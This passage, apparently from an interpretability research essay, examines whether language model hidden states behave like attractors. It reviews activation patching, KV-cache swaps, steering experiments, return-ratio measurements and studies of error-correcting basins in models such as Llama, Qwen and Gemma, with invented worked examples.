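Even a patch that stays in the cache leaves most of the old context intact, and the model can rebuild its old state from that context. The two-topic model from the section on lock-in, in which each token changes the odds by a factor of nine, shows how strong this effect can be. One version of that model recounts all the tokens at every step, while the other keeps a running total and adds only the newest token. Without intervention, both versions produce any given text with the same probability.

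After the tokens AAA, the odds of topic A are 729:1. The experimenter replaces the newest hidden state with one from a run that wrote BBB, where those odds are 1:729.

| Version | Next token is B | Text ends up on topic A |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, either version | 10% | 99.9% |
| Patched, counts again | 90% | 98.9% |
| Patched, running total | 90% | 0.1% |

The flip rate depends on where each version of the model stores its information, and neither version has a restoring force. In the version that counts again at each step, the patch usually produces a single B. At the next step, the model counts AAAB, computes odds of 81:1 for topic A and continues almost as before, which can look like resistance to a complete replacement of the state. In the version with the running total, the same patch flips nearly every run, which might look like a jump into another basin.

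Real transformers can store information in both ways. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found that a model may compute a conclusion from a field in its prompt and store it at later punctuation marks, line breaks and section breaks. The field's own keys and values then have little effect, but removing the stored conclusions changed the model's decision. A patch that misses these positions leaves the old conclusion in the cache, and the run can return to it.

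*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) replaced the cached keys and values across a row of 100 dots, where the donor and recipient text was identical. Models had to solve small systems of equations after the dots. In 409 pairs of problems, the replacement changed the answer 34.7% of the time, but the donor's answer appeared in only 6.4% of cases. The hidden states at the dots therefore influenced the answer, although most of the changed answers were wrong. Counting every changed answer as a flip would have overstated the transfer about fivefold.

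### Crossing the written token with the donor state

A patch usually changes the next token as well as the cache, so an ordinary flip rate mixes the two effects. To separate them, the experimenter can choose the token and the state independently. In the Myanmar example, the recipient has just written "The capital is". The experimenter patches in the donor's state at "is" in half of the runs, then forces either "Yangon" or "Naypyidaw" as the next word in every run, which gives four conditions. All hooks are then removed and the rest of the text is sampled. Because the next word is fixed, the patch can affect the later text only through the cache.

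The table shows five possible results, all invented. Each cell gives the share of texts that end with Naypyidaw as the answer.

| Pattern | Yangon, own state | Yangon, donor state | Naypyidaw, own state | Naypyidaw, donor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token decides | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| State decides | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Both add up | 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| Neither matters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
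| Both needed | 10% | 12% | 15% | 90% |

If only the token affects the outcome, the model is probably conditioning on the text it has written. The patch may have missed the relevant state, though, so the experimenter should repeat the test at other layers and positions before drawing this conclusion. If only the hidden state affects the outcome, that is evidence for a hidden plan that persists after a contradictory word. If neither does, either the prompt or the earlier text keeps the outcome fixed, or both changes were too small to cross the boundary between two basins.

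The third pattern is what we would expect if the token and the state both act as evidence. The odds of Naypyidaw in the four cells are 1:9, 1:3, 3:1 and 9:1. Changing the token multiplies the odds by 27 whichever state is present, and changing the state multiplies them by 3 whichever token is present, so the two effects add in log-odds.

In the last row, the two effects do not simply multiply. The donor state alone multiplies the odds of Naypyidaw by 1.23 and the token alone by 1.59. Multiplying these effects would raise its share to about 18%, but the observed share is 90%. We would expect this if two small disturbances each wear off alone but cross a boundary together. This would be the most interesting result for an attractor hypothesis, but the model may instead compare the written word with its earlier state and accept the word only if the two agree.

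Experiments on Claude Opus 4.1 suggest that models can make such comparisons. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted an unlikely word into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally said it had not. It tended to call the same word intentional when the experimenters had added a vector for that word's concept to the model's hidden states at earlier positions. They also tried vectors for unrelated words, and found no similar effect when they added the matching vector only after the inserted word. The hidden states before the word therefore affected whether the model called it intentional, even though the word itself stayed the same.

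*When Every Choice Is Correct* comes closer to the full design. The model, which could answer with different numbers, wrote 17 in its normal state and 15 after a small internal edit just before the answer. Both numbers begin with the digit 1, so the experimenters could exchange parts of the cache between the two runs while keeping the written token the same. The edit had changed keys and values only at that position in layers 30 to 35. Exchanging the cached keys and values in layers 32 and 33 moved the margin between the two continuations by about 68% of its full difference, in either direction.

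The answers responded less evenly. Each of the three two-layer exchanges tried restored 17 in the edited run, but none of them alone produced 15 in the normal run. A deeper basin for 17 could explain this, but so could unequal starting margins. Suppose the margin in favour of 17 is 3 in the normal run and $-1$ in the edited run. The difference is 4, and 68% of that is 2.72. Adding 2.72 to $-1$ gives 1.72, which changes the answer to 17, but subtracting it from 3 leaves 0.28, so the answer is still 17. Experimenters should therefore measure margins as well as answers.

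A simpler comparison changes the text in some runs and the hidden state in others. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) either replaced the sentence in which a reasoning model proposes an answer with a more or less confident one, or steered the hidden state of the sentence's last token along a direction associated with confidence. Steering changed the probability of backtracking more reliably. The internal signal seems to matter more than the wording at that point, although the result also depends on the strength of each intervention.

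### Replacing the cache and patching for longer

If changing one state has little effect, the experimenter can replace more of the cache, up to all of it. Since the cache is the model's full state, a recipient with the donor's entire cache and newest token will continue exactly as the donor would, apart from the randomness of sampling. A flip after a full replacement therefore checks the software but provides no evidence of a basin. In most current models the keys also encode positions, so the two texts should have the same length.

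The most useful results come from replacing more than one state but less than the whole cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) exchanges caches between a fine-tuned model and the original. It transfers the cache for the prompt without its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and all generated tokens. It also extends the transferred part one token at a time. Doing this with two runs of the same model would show how much of one run's cache is needed to flip the other. An abrupt flip would not establish a boundary between basins, because steadily accumulating evidence can also produce one.

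Patching over several steps also makes the disturbance stronger. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) contrasts ordinary steering, which changes the hidden state at each new step, with a single change to the stored keys and values after the prompt. The repeated changes can build up across layers and tokens. The single change avoids this build-up, although all later tokens can still attend to it.

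How long an effect lasts depends on whether the experimenter stops intervening or continues throughout the answer. *VERS* (2026) reduces expressions of doubt in reasoning models by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in a single answer. Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph. Because the vector was added repeatedly throughout the answer, the result cannot show whether the change would have lasted by itself. To test for attractors, an experimenter would patch the hidden state for a fixed number of steps, stop, and then track the rest of the generation. Even then, the altered keys and values would remain in the cache, and any words that the patch caused the model to write would remain in the text.

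*VERS* also controlled for those words by running each finished answer through the model twice, with and without steering at the original places, and comparing the probability of every token. Since the tokens are the same in both passes, any difference comes from the hidden states alone. The same comparison would show how much of a patch's effect still depends on the altered cache after 10 or 50 tokens.

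### What a single state can carry

A single patch can redirect a whole text only if one hidden state contains information about more than the next token. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that it does in *Future Lens*. They transplanted a hidden state from the end of a passage, such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", into the last position of an unrelated prompt. They then checked whether the model, GPT-J-6B, would predict the rest of "New York City".

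The model predicted the second token ahead with about 48% accuracy at the best layers, which were in the middle of the network. Statistics of neighbouring word pairs predicted it with 20.1% accuracy. For this test, the correct first token, such as "New", was already in the recipient's text, so part of the prediction was ordinary language modelling. Pal and colleagues also selected passages where the model had predicted the next token correctly. According to their formulas, they kept the patch in place whenever they extended the text, which has the same effect as storing it in the cache.

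Accuracy depended heavily on the recipient prompt. Pal and colleagues obtained the 48% with a prompt they had trained, layer by layer, to bring out the information in the transplanted state. When the donor's last token was a lower-case word after a space, accuracy at layer 14 was 52% with the trained prompt and 19% with hand-written ones. A patch can therefore fail because the recipient doesn't use the information, even when the donor state contains it.

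Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether inserting a single hidden state can help a model solve a maths problem. They used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the donor run, the model worked through a problem step by step. In the recipient run, the model was given the same problem and told to answer with only the final number. Mehrafarin and colleagues copied the hidden state of one donor token into the last position of the recipient's prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They repeated this for every donor token and about half of the layers.

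| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solves | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average success of a patch, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Average success of a patch, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Average success of a patch, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

The third row is impressive mainly because of the number of attempts. Llama had roughly 2,400 patches per problem, as estimated from the paper's figures. If each patch independently had only a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99% of the problems. The average success rates are more informative because they show that a randomly chosen patch often helps.

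It is less clear what the patch transfers. Llama answered correctly in 62.5% of the patched runs where it wrote out full reasoning, but in only 10.8% of those where it gave a bare answer, hardly more than the 8.7% without a patch. States from the first quarter of the donor's reasoning worked best, although the donor had done little of the calculation by then. Both findings suggest that many patches mainly make the model start reasoning, even though it was instructed otherwise. It can then solve the problem from the question, which is still in its prompt.

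The results from Qwen's last layer support this interpretation. Patches worked most often there, 35.3% of the time. A patch at the last layer cannot alter the cache, so under greedy decoding it only makes the model write the token that the donor state predicts. Forcing that token directly would have produced the same text, so the success at this layer can be explained without a hidden solution.

The same caution applies to problems that the donor got wrong. Llama's step-by-step reasoning failed on 211 problems, and for all but six of them, at least one patch gave the right answer. On average, 12.6% of the patches succeeded. In one problem, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question is how many additional hours it needs for another 2,000 miles. The donor found the correct 5 hours and then subtracted 3. The patched run calculated the speed again from the question and stopped at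 5. The donor state may have contained the solution, but the result is equally consistent with the recipient solving the problem afresh. The recipient's text also didn't include the donor's mistaken reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether a run that has gone wrong resists correction.

Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems in Llama and rotated the donor vectors while keeping their length constant. The patches worked less often the further the vectors were rotated.

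| Cosine similarity to the original state | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Random directions worked for only 20.7% of the patches that had already succeeded, so the direction of the donor state clearly matters. The other 79.3% did not necessarily carry a solution, however, because a random vector also destroys any signal to begin reasoning. A more direct test would use donor states from the step-by-step solution to a different problem. If these worked about as well, the patches would be transferring a way of answering rather than a solution.

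### Plans that precede the word

If a model plans a word in advance, the plan should affect the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested this with the English article, which is "an" before "eye" and "a" before "heart". They collected questions that suggest one noun or the other and computed the average difference between the hidden states at the end of the two kinds of question. They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at a single token at the end of the question.

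In all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering changed the noun the model gave and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before it. This is good evidence that information about a coming answer can affect earlier words. However, the steering vector could also encode the article directly, because the two sets of questions differ in article as well. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring one internal feature that both represents the future token and influences the tokens before it.

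Maar and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test longer stretches of text, steering the model at the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B normally completed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two completions differ from the third word, well before the rhyme. To test this effect systematically, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. It still tended to choose a word with the intended rhyme, so the earlier words in the second line had already made that rhyme more likely.

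To trace how the information reached the second line, they also patched the outputs of two attention heads in four couplets from Gemma 2 9B. This alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next-token logits. Throughout the second line, these heads read from the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The model can keep reading the plan from the cache, so it does not need to pass it from token to token.

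*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used activation patching to locate such plans. In Gemma 3 27B, the causal influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. All the other models in the study, including Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, continued to depend on the rhyme word. Their states at the line break also contained information about the rhyme, but patching gave no sign that the models used it. In such a model, a disturbed state in the second line could recover simply because the model can still read the rhyme word.

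Plans of this kind arise from the text so far, so they do not show that a model has several stable outcomes for one prompt. A plan may still make a run hard to redirect. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that hidden states, read before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, predicted with over 90% accuracy whether it would call an external tool. Steering towards or against a tool call usually made the reasoning longer, and the text contained either objections to the new direction or justifications for it. Both results fit a model reconciling a changed state with an unchanged prompt.

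### Depth

The layer determines both how strongly a patch acts and how much of it remains in the cache. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, measured the strength of the effect with 144 prompts such as "Four months from May is". In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they shifted the hidden state of either a word in the question or the final token. Shifting the question word's hidden state worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the final token's worked in roughly the last third.

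This pattern suggests that the final token receives the information it needs from the question in the first two thirds of the network. If one patches it too early, later layers can still bring in the original information from other positions. Guda observed a related recovery after rotating a few important directions of the hidden state by about 100 degrees at one eighth of the network's depth. In the seven models without specialised sub-networks or unusual architectures, those directions were within 2 degrees of normal by the next-to-last layer. Haim and McNamee scored only the logits for the twelve months, so their boundary between early and late layers may lie elsewhere for longer texts.

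Choosing the layer for a patch at the newest position involves a trade-off between changing the next token and changing later text. In a model with 28 layers, a patch after layer 24 can have a strong effect on the next token but changes the keys and values of only four layers. A patch after layer 4 changes those of 24 layers, but attention to the undisturbed context can weaken its effect in later layers. The best layer for changing the next token may therefore be a poor choice for changing the rest of the text. An experimenter should measure the two effects separately, holding the next token constant when measuring the effect on later text.

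The results at the two ends of such a sweep are known in advance. Replacing the vector before the first layer is the same as replacing the token, because the model has no other access to that token. Replacing it after the last layer is the same as drawing the next token from the donor's probabilities. If the program does not reproduce both results, its measurements at the layers in between cannot be trusted.

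## Disturbing the hidden state and measuring its return

Activation patching tests what information a hidden state carries. To test whether a hidden state returns after a disturbance, an experimenter adds a disturbance of known size and direction, stops intervening, and compares the run with an undisturbed one. Both runs start from the same text and use the same sampling rule, so their hidden states initially differ only because of the disturbance.

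### The return ratio

Let $h_k$ be the twin's hidden state after $k$ steps and $h'_k$ that of the disturbed run, where a step is either one layer or one token. The distance between the runs is $d(k) = \lVert h'_k - h_k \rVert$, and the return ratio is

$$R(k) = \frac{d(k)}{d(0)}.$$

A ratio that falls to 0 means the state has returned, one that stays at 1 means the disturbance persists, and one that rises means it grows. In the one-dimensional system $x' = x - x^3$, starting at rest at 1, a push down to 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.18 after one unit of time and 0.03 after two. A push down to $-0.1$ gives 1.15 after one unit and 1.80 after four, because the system is moving to the other attractor, at $-1$.

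For small disturbances, the Jacobian predicts the ratio. The Jacobian $J_i$ of step $i$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. For a small push in the direction $u$, a vector of length 1,

$$R(k) \approx \lVert J_k \cdots J_2 J_1 u \rVert.$$

The ratio therefore lies between the smallest and largest singular values of the product, which are the factors by which the product scales disturbances in its least and most sensitive directions. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of $-2$ at the attractor gives a predicted ratio of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, after one unit of time. The push to 0.8 gives 0.18 instead because it is too large for this small-disturbance prediction to be accurate. In token time, the derivatives have to cover the whole cache.

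A single early measurement can mislead. Suppose that every step of a two-dimensional system multiplies the state by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every disturbance eventually dies out, but a push along the second coordinate first grows to four times its original size. Its ratio is still 2.0 after four steps and doesn't fall below 1 until the sixth. An experimenter should therefore plot $R(k)$ over the whole range instead of choosing one $k$.

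In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the state it receives, so its Jacobian is $I + J_F$, where $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the update. Jaca and colleagues write out what this does to a disturbance $\delta$:

$$\lVert (I + J_F)\,\delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lVert J_F\,\delta \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top} J_F\,\delta.$$

The first two terms can only preserve or enlarge the disturbance. A layer can shrink it only by changing its update in a direction that opposes the disturbance, which makes the last term negative. Active correction across layers can be defined precisely as this opposing change.

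### Raising the push until the outcome changes

To find a boundary, the experimenter doubles the size of the push until the outcome changes, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest size that failed and the smallest that worked. The experimenter generates a batch of continuations at each size. In an invented example, a push of 20% of the hidden state's length switches 3% of the continuations from Yangon to Naypyidaw, and a push of 40% switches 85%. At 30% the share is 32%, and at 35% it is 61%, so the boundary along this direction, where half the continuations switch, is at about 33%.

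The direction of the push matters as much as its size. A random push may never lead to the other outcome, so the main series of pushes should point toward the average hidden state of runs that reached that outcome, with random pushes of equal size for comparison. The experimenter should also count the texts that reach neither outcome. If their share rises as the pushes get larger, the pushes are disrupting the generation.

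The two-topic model showed that a threshold alone does not establish a basin. The return ratio just below the threshold is more informative, because an attractor still brings the state back from close to a boundary, but slowly. In the one-dimensional system, a push of 0.9 leaves 82% of the distance after one unit of time, compared with 18% for a push of 0.2, but after four units only 2% of the distance from the 0.9 push remains. In the two-topic model, the ratio would stay at 1.

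### Fixed and free tokens

Measuring the return across successive tokens requires two versions of the test. In the first, the experimenter forces both runs to use the undisturbed twin's tokens, so the disturbance can reach later positions only through the cached keys and values. This version measures what happens to the hidden disturbance without feedback through the text. In the second, which includes that feedback, each run samples its own tokens using the same random numbers, so the texts diverge only when the disturbance changes the probabilities enough to change a sampled token.

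With fixed tokens, the ratio must be measured in layers above the disturbed one, as with patching. It will usually drop sharply at the first new token, because that token's state starts from its own embedding and the disturbance reaches it only through attention. The decline after that is more informative, but it can also have a trivial cause. If attention is spread evenly over the text, the weight on position 40 falls from 1/41 to 1/80 between positions 41 and 80, so the effect of a disturbance at position 40 roughly halves even though nothing has restored the state.

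To test whether disturbances fade only through forgetting, the experimenter can take runs heading for Yangon and runs heading for Naypyidaw, slightly disturb the hidden state in some of each, and append the same neutral passage to all of them. If there are two attractors, the effects of the disturbances fade but the difference between the Yangon and Naypyidaw runs persists, whereas forgetting makes both fade.

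With free tokens, the hidden states of two runs can stay far apart because the runs express the same answer in different words, so a large ratio does not mean that the disturbed run has left its basin. The experimenter also has to label the outcomes and compare the distance with the distance between two undisturbed runs sampled with different random seeds.

### Growing norms can look like recovery

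Researchers commonly measure recovery across layers by the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This measure is seriously flawed because it rises even when the disturbance stays the same. Hidden states grow in norm as layers add to them, as Fernando and Guitchounts observed in Llama 3.1 8B, so an unchanged disturbance becomes smaller relative to the state.

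Suppose the undisturbed state has length 10 and the experimenter adds a disturbance of length 5 at a right angle to it. Over the following layers, the undisturbed state's length doubles three times. If the disturbance stays at a right angle and has length $d$ when the undisturbed state has length $n$, the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states is $1/\sqrt{1 + (d/n)^2}$. The table compares three invented cases. Each cell gives the length of the disturbance, then the cosine.

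| What the layers do to the push | State length 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 / 0.894 | 5 / 0.970 | 5 / 0.992 | 5 / 0.998 |
| Enlarge it | 5 / 0.894 | 7.1 / 0.943 | 10 / 0.970 | 14.1 / 0.985 |
| Remove it | 5 / 0.894 | 2.5 / 0.992 | 1.3 / 1.000 | 0.6 / 1.000 |

The cosine approaches 1 in all three cases, even the one in which the disturbance nearly triples. The return ratio distinguishes them, with final values of 1.0, 2.8 and 0.13.

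Comparison with a passive copy removes the artefact from the cosine as well. At every later layer, the experimenter adds the original push, unchanged, to the undisturbed state and computes the cosine between the result and the undisturbed state. Only a rise beyond this passive curve is evidence of active correction. Each layer normalises the state before using it, so as a push of constant length shrinks relative to the state, it has less influence on later updates. This can make a model robust even when nothing draws the state back.

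### Recovery in a plane and along one direction

Fernando and Guitchounts pooled hidden states from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found the two directions along which the states varied most. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane defined by these directions. For one prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they replaced the last token's state with the state reconstructed from each grid point, then followed its path over the next twelve half-layers.

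Hidden states disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closest to the undisturbed path, while those disturbed at layer 0 or 31 often ended far from it. The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but layers 15 and 23 are in the middle and upper part of a 32-layer network. The poor result at layer 31 is also hard to interpret, because the state has almost no layers left in which to recover.

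The reconstruction makes the disturbance much larger than it appears in the plane. It keeps two coordinates and sets the other 4,094 to their average, which erases nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another. This would happen even if the state were moved to its own point on the grid. Since the states come from all layers and grow with depth, the plane probably shows mainly how deep in the network a state is. If so, a return to the path would mean that the state looks typical for its depth, but the prompt's content could still be missing. Comparing the full states and the next-token probabilities would show whether it is. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest adding noise or swapping states between texts as more realistic tests.

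In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured recovery while studying whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can report changes to its own hidden states. They built vectors for concepts such as betrayal and recursion, scaled each to a chosen length, and added them to the hidden states of one sentence in the prompt. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states then returned toward 1 over the later layers, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens disturbances.

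Growing norms would by themselves produce the cosine result. The other measurement is better evidence because it is in absolute units, so a disturbance that later layers left unchanged would keep its full value. But it covers only one of 4,096 dimensions. If later layers rotate the disturbance by 60 degrees, this component halves while the total distance stays the same. The paper does not report the total distance, so the disturbance may have changed direction instead of disappearing.

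Another of their experiments suggests that the push did not simply disappear. The model could identify which of ten sentences they had disturbed up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. In a version with five sentences and a push at layer 2, the accuracy of predictions read from the last token's state rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The push fades along its own direction while information about it accumulates at another position, so a return measured at one position does not mean that the whole state has returned.

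When Hahami and colleagues injected the vectors at layer 11 or later, accuracy fell to chance or below. They attribute this partly to the recovery, but a vector injected at layer 20 has fewer layers left in which to fade than one injected at layer 2. They also used the same strengths at every layer, although the hidden state grows in length across layers, so a late injection is smaller relative to the state. Scaling the strength to the state's length would show how much of the decline comes from this.

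### Basins between natural states

The most thorough study of attraction in depth is Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They tested two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Instead of pushing a state once, they moved it around a circle:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta).$$

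Here $\hat{x}$ is the direction of the original state $x$, and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it. They passed every point of the circle through one or more layers $f$ and measured how fast the output $\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta))$ moved as the angle $\theta$ changed. Dividing this speed by $\lVert x \rVert$ gives the return ratio for a very small push along the circle. All points have the same length and pass through the same layers, so growth in length with depth cannot create differences between them.

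The speed was low around the original state and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call the low region an attracting basin, in the sense that the layers spread nearby states apart less there than elsewhere. Because they compare speeds around the circle, a region can meet this definition without a return ratio below 1. For example, if the ratio is 1.2 at the original state and 2.5 at 90 degrees, the speed is clearly lower around the original state, but a small push there still grows by 20%.

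They also compared natural states, taken from real text, with synthetic ones. They made the synthetic states by drawing random directions and matching the lengths, by shuffling each coordinate among the natural states, or by sampling from a Gaussian with the natural states' mean and covariance. When they varied the angle, the change in a natural state's length across a layer often had a small local peak at the state itself. The synthetic states lacked this peak or had a much weaker one, and they often shrank where natural states grew.

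A threshold on this growth separated natural from Gaussian states well at the best layers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen. At the last layers tested, the separation was close to chance in Llama and Qwen. When the researchers injected synthetic states, the growth for those states gradually approached the natural rate over further layers. This suggests that the layers move unusual states toward a more typical region, but it does not show a return to a particular state, because a synthetic state has no original to return to.

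The strongest evidence for separate basins comes from circles that pass through two natural states. After several layers, the speed peaked between the two states, so the layers had pulled apart the states on either side of the peak. The unstable point at 0 in the one-dimensional system also pushes nearby states apart. Pairs of synthetic states had no such peak and appeared to share one basin. The height of the peak distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an area under the curve of 0.938 to 0.996. A single layer did not produce a clear difference between them.

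These barriers occur between states from random positions in random documents. There would therefore be very many basins, roughly one for every kind of token in context, and most of the barriers would not separate competing answers to the same question. Finlayson and colleagues also looked along directions that correspond to a particular behaviour, which is more relevant to lock-in.

One such direction, the difference between the average states after harmful and harmless requests, separates refusals from compliant answers in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found two low-speed regions along this direction, one containing the states of refusals and the other those of compliant answers. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and moved its state into the refusal region at only the first position of the response. The model refused, and its later states also tended to lie in the refusal region.

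A push at one position changed a whole answer, but the paper shows this on one harmless prompt and gives no success rate. The push may also have made the model write a typical opening of a refusal, which it then continued as it would continue any text. To separate the push's direct effect from the effect of those opening words, the experimenters would have to force the same first words with and without the push. To show a boundary, they would also need to find smaller pushes that the model recovers from.

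In their quantitative test, they took the difference between the average layer 16 states of English and Chinese Wikipedia texts in Llama 3.1 8B and added it to English states. Their adaptive method chooses a strength for each token that places the state where speed is lowest in the neighbouring region. They compared it with fixed strengths and with an oracle that tries different strengths and keeps the best one for each token. The table shows how often greedy decoding gave a non-Chinese or a Chinese next token. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

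| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The adaptive method produced less non-Chinese output than the tuned fixed strength, by 0.63 percentage points on Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and by 1.57 points on other text. Each test had 10,000 tokens, so the differences are 63 and 157 tokens. The paper's headline reduction of 19% is the relative change on the other text. The adaptive method closed 9% of the gap to the oracle on Wikipedia and 37% on the other text.

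The gain is real but small, and it could be explained without attraction. Tokens may need different steering strengths, which the speed curve may help predict. A useful comparison would be a rule that adjusts the strength for each token without using the curve, such as moving every state to the average Chinese value along the steering direction. The test also stops at the next token, so it does not show whether the model would have continued in Chinese.

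In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the start-of-text marker. This isolates the feed-forward part of the layers, which they consider mainly responsible for error correction. The growth curves looked similar with the full context. But a model generating text attends to its earlier tokens at every step, which could either restore a disturbed state or prolong the disturbance.

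### Plateaus, repair and clusters

Several earlier studies found that a model's output hardly changes until a disturbance to its hidden state reaches a certain size. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that when one input's state is moved gradually to another's, little changes downstream for most of the way, and then the behaviour switches suddenly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes stable regions with highly sensitive boundaries. These regions became more distinct with training and model size.

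The output can stay the same even when the hidden state has changed. Later layers may not use the part of the state that changed, or the softmax probabilities may already be so close to 0 or 1 that the change has no visible effect. The return ratio would then stay at 1 even though the output shows a plateau. An experimenter who finds a plateau therefore still has to measure the distance between the hidden states.

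Plateaus seem to depend on what the state represents. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial states from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active components. These artificial states did not have the plateaus that real ones have.

The direction of the push also affects its apparent strength. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed states along "pure" directions, which they obtained from contrasting pairs of prompts, and along mixtures of two such directions. The model was less robust to the pure directions. They described the effective size of a push with components $a_1, a_2, \dots$ by the norm

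$$\lVert a \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and found that values of $p$ above 2 fit the results. With $p = 4$, for example, a pure push of length 1 has an effective size of 1, while an equal mixture of two directions has an effective size of only 0.84. An equal mixture of 100 has 0.32. If the formula extends to such mixtures, a random push will greatly overstate a model's resistance, because it spreads its length over many components. In a toy model with known features, the method recovered $p > 2$ along the true directions and values closer to 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

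In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate for a change to an earlier part. Finlayson and colleagues cite Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, as evidence of this. But correction between layers need not lead back to a particular outcome. If a layer cancels 40% of whatever the previous layer wrote, it cancels 40% of any disturbance in that output, but it also shrinks useful differences between two texts by the same proportion. This resembles the forgetting rule from the section on lock-in, which shrinks every gap without holding the state in any particular place.

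*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of a simplified transformer with one attention head, normalisation and no feed-forward part. Under its assumptions, the model has two literal attractors across layers: the token vectors approach one of two opposite points, $\xi$ and $-\xi$, as the number of layers goes to infinity. $\xi$ is the leading eigenvector of the attention value matrix, whose leading eigenvalue must be positive.

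They illustrate the mechanism with a single number that changes with depth $t$:

$$x' = (1 - x^2)\,(x - r(t)).$$

The attractors are at 1 and $-1$, and $r(t)$ is the unstable point between them. If $r$ is always 0, the equation becomes $x' = x - x^3$. If $r$ moves, the boundary between the basins moves with it, and if it moves fast enough, it can trap the state between the attractors. In a real network, the boundary may also move from one layer to the next.

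Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions, such as a symmetric value matrix, are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models. Their simulations used 200 layers with weights that met the assumptions, and 5,000 repeated blocks with random weights. The two endpoints depend on the weights and are not connected to particular answers. If every token ended at one of two points, its final vector could encode only one binary choice, which is far too little information to predict the next word.

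### Disturbances that grow

Jaca and colleagues measured Jacobians in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found signs of instability. In every layer, the largest singular value was above 1 for both the attention and the feed-forward part, so each part can amplify a small disturbance in its most sensitive direction. In the feed-forward part, the average squared amplification over all directions was also above 1, except in the first few layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct.

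Normalisation counteracts some of this by removing the part of a push that points along the state and dividing the rest by the state's root-mean-square size. If that size is 4, a feed-forward part that doubles its input turns a push of length 1 into a change of 0.5 in the update. A singular value of 2 inside a layer therefore does not mean that the layer as a whole doubles the disturbance.

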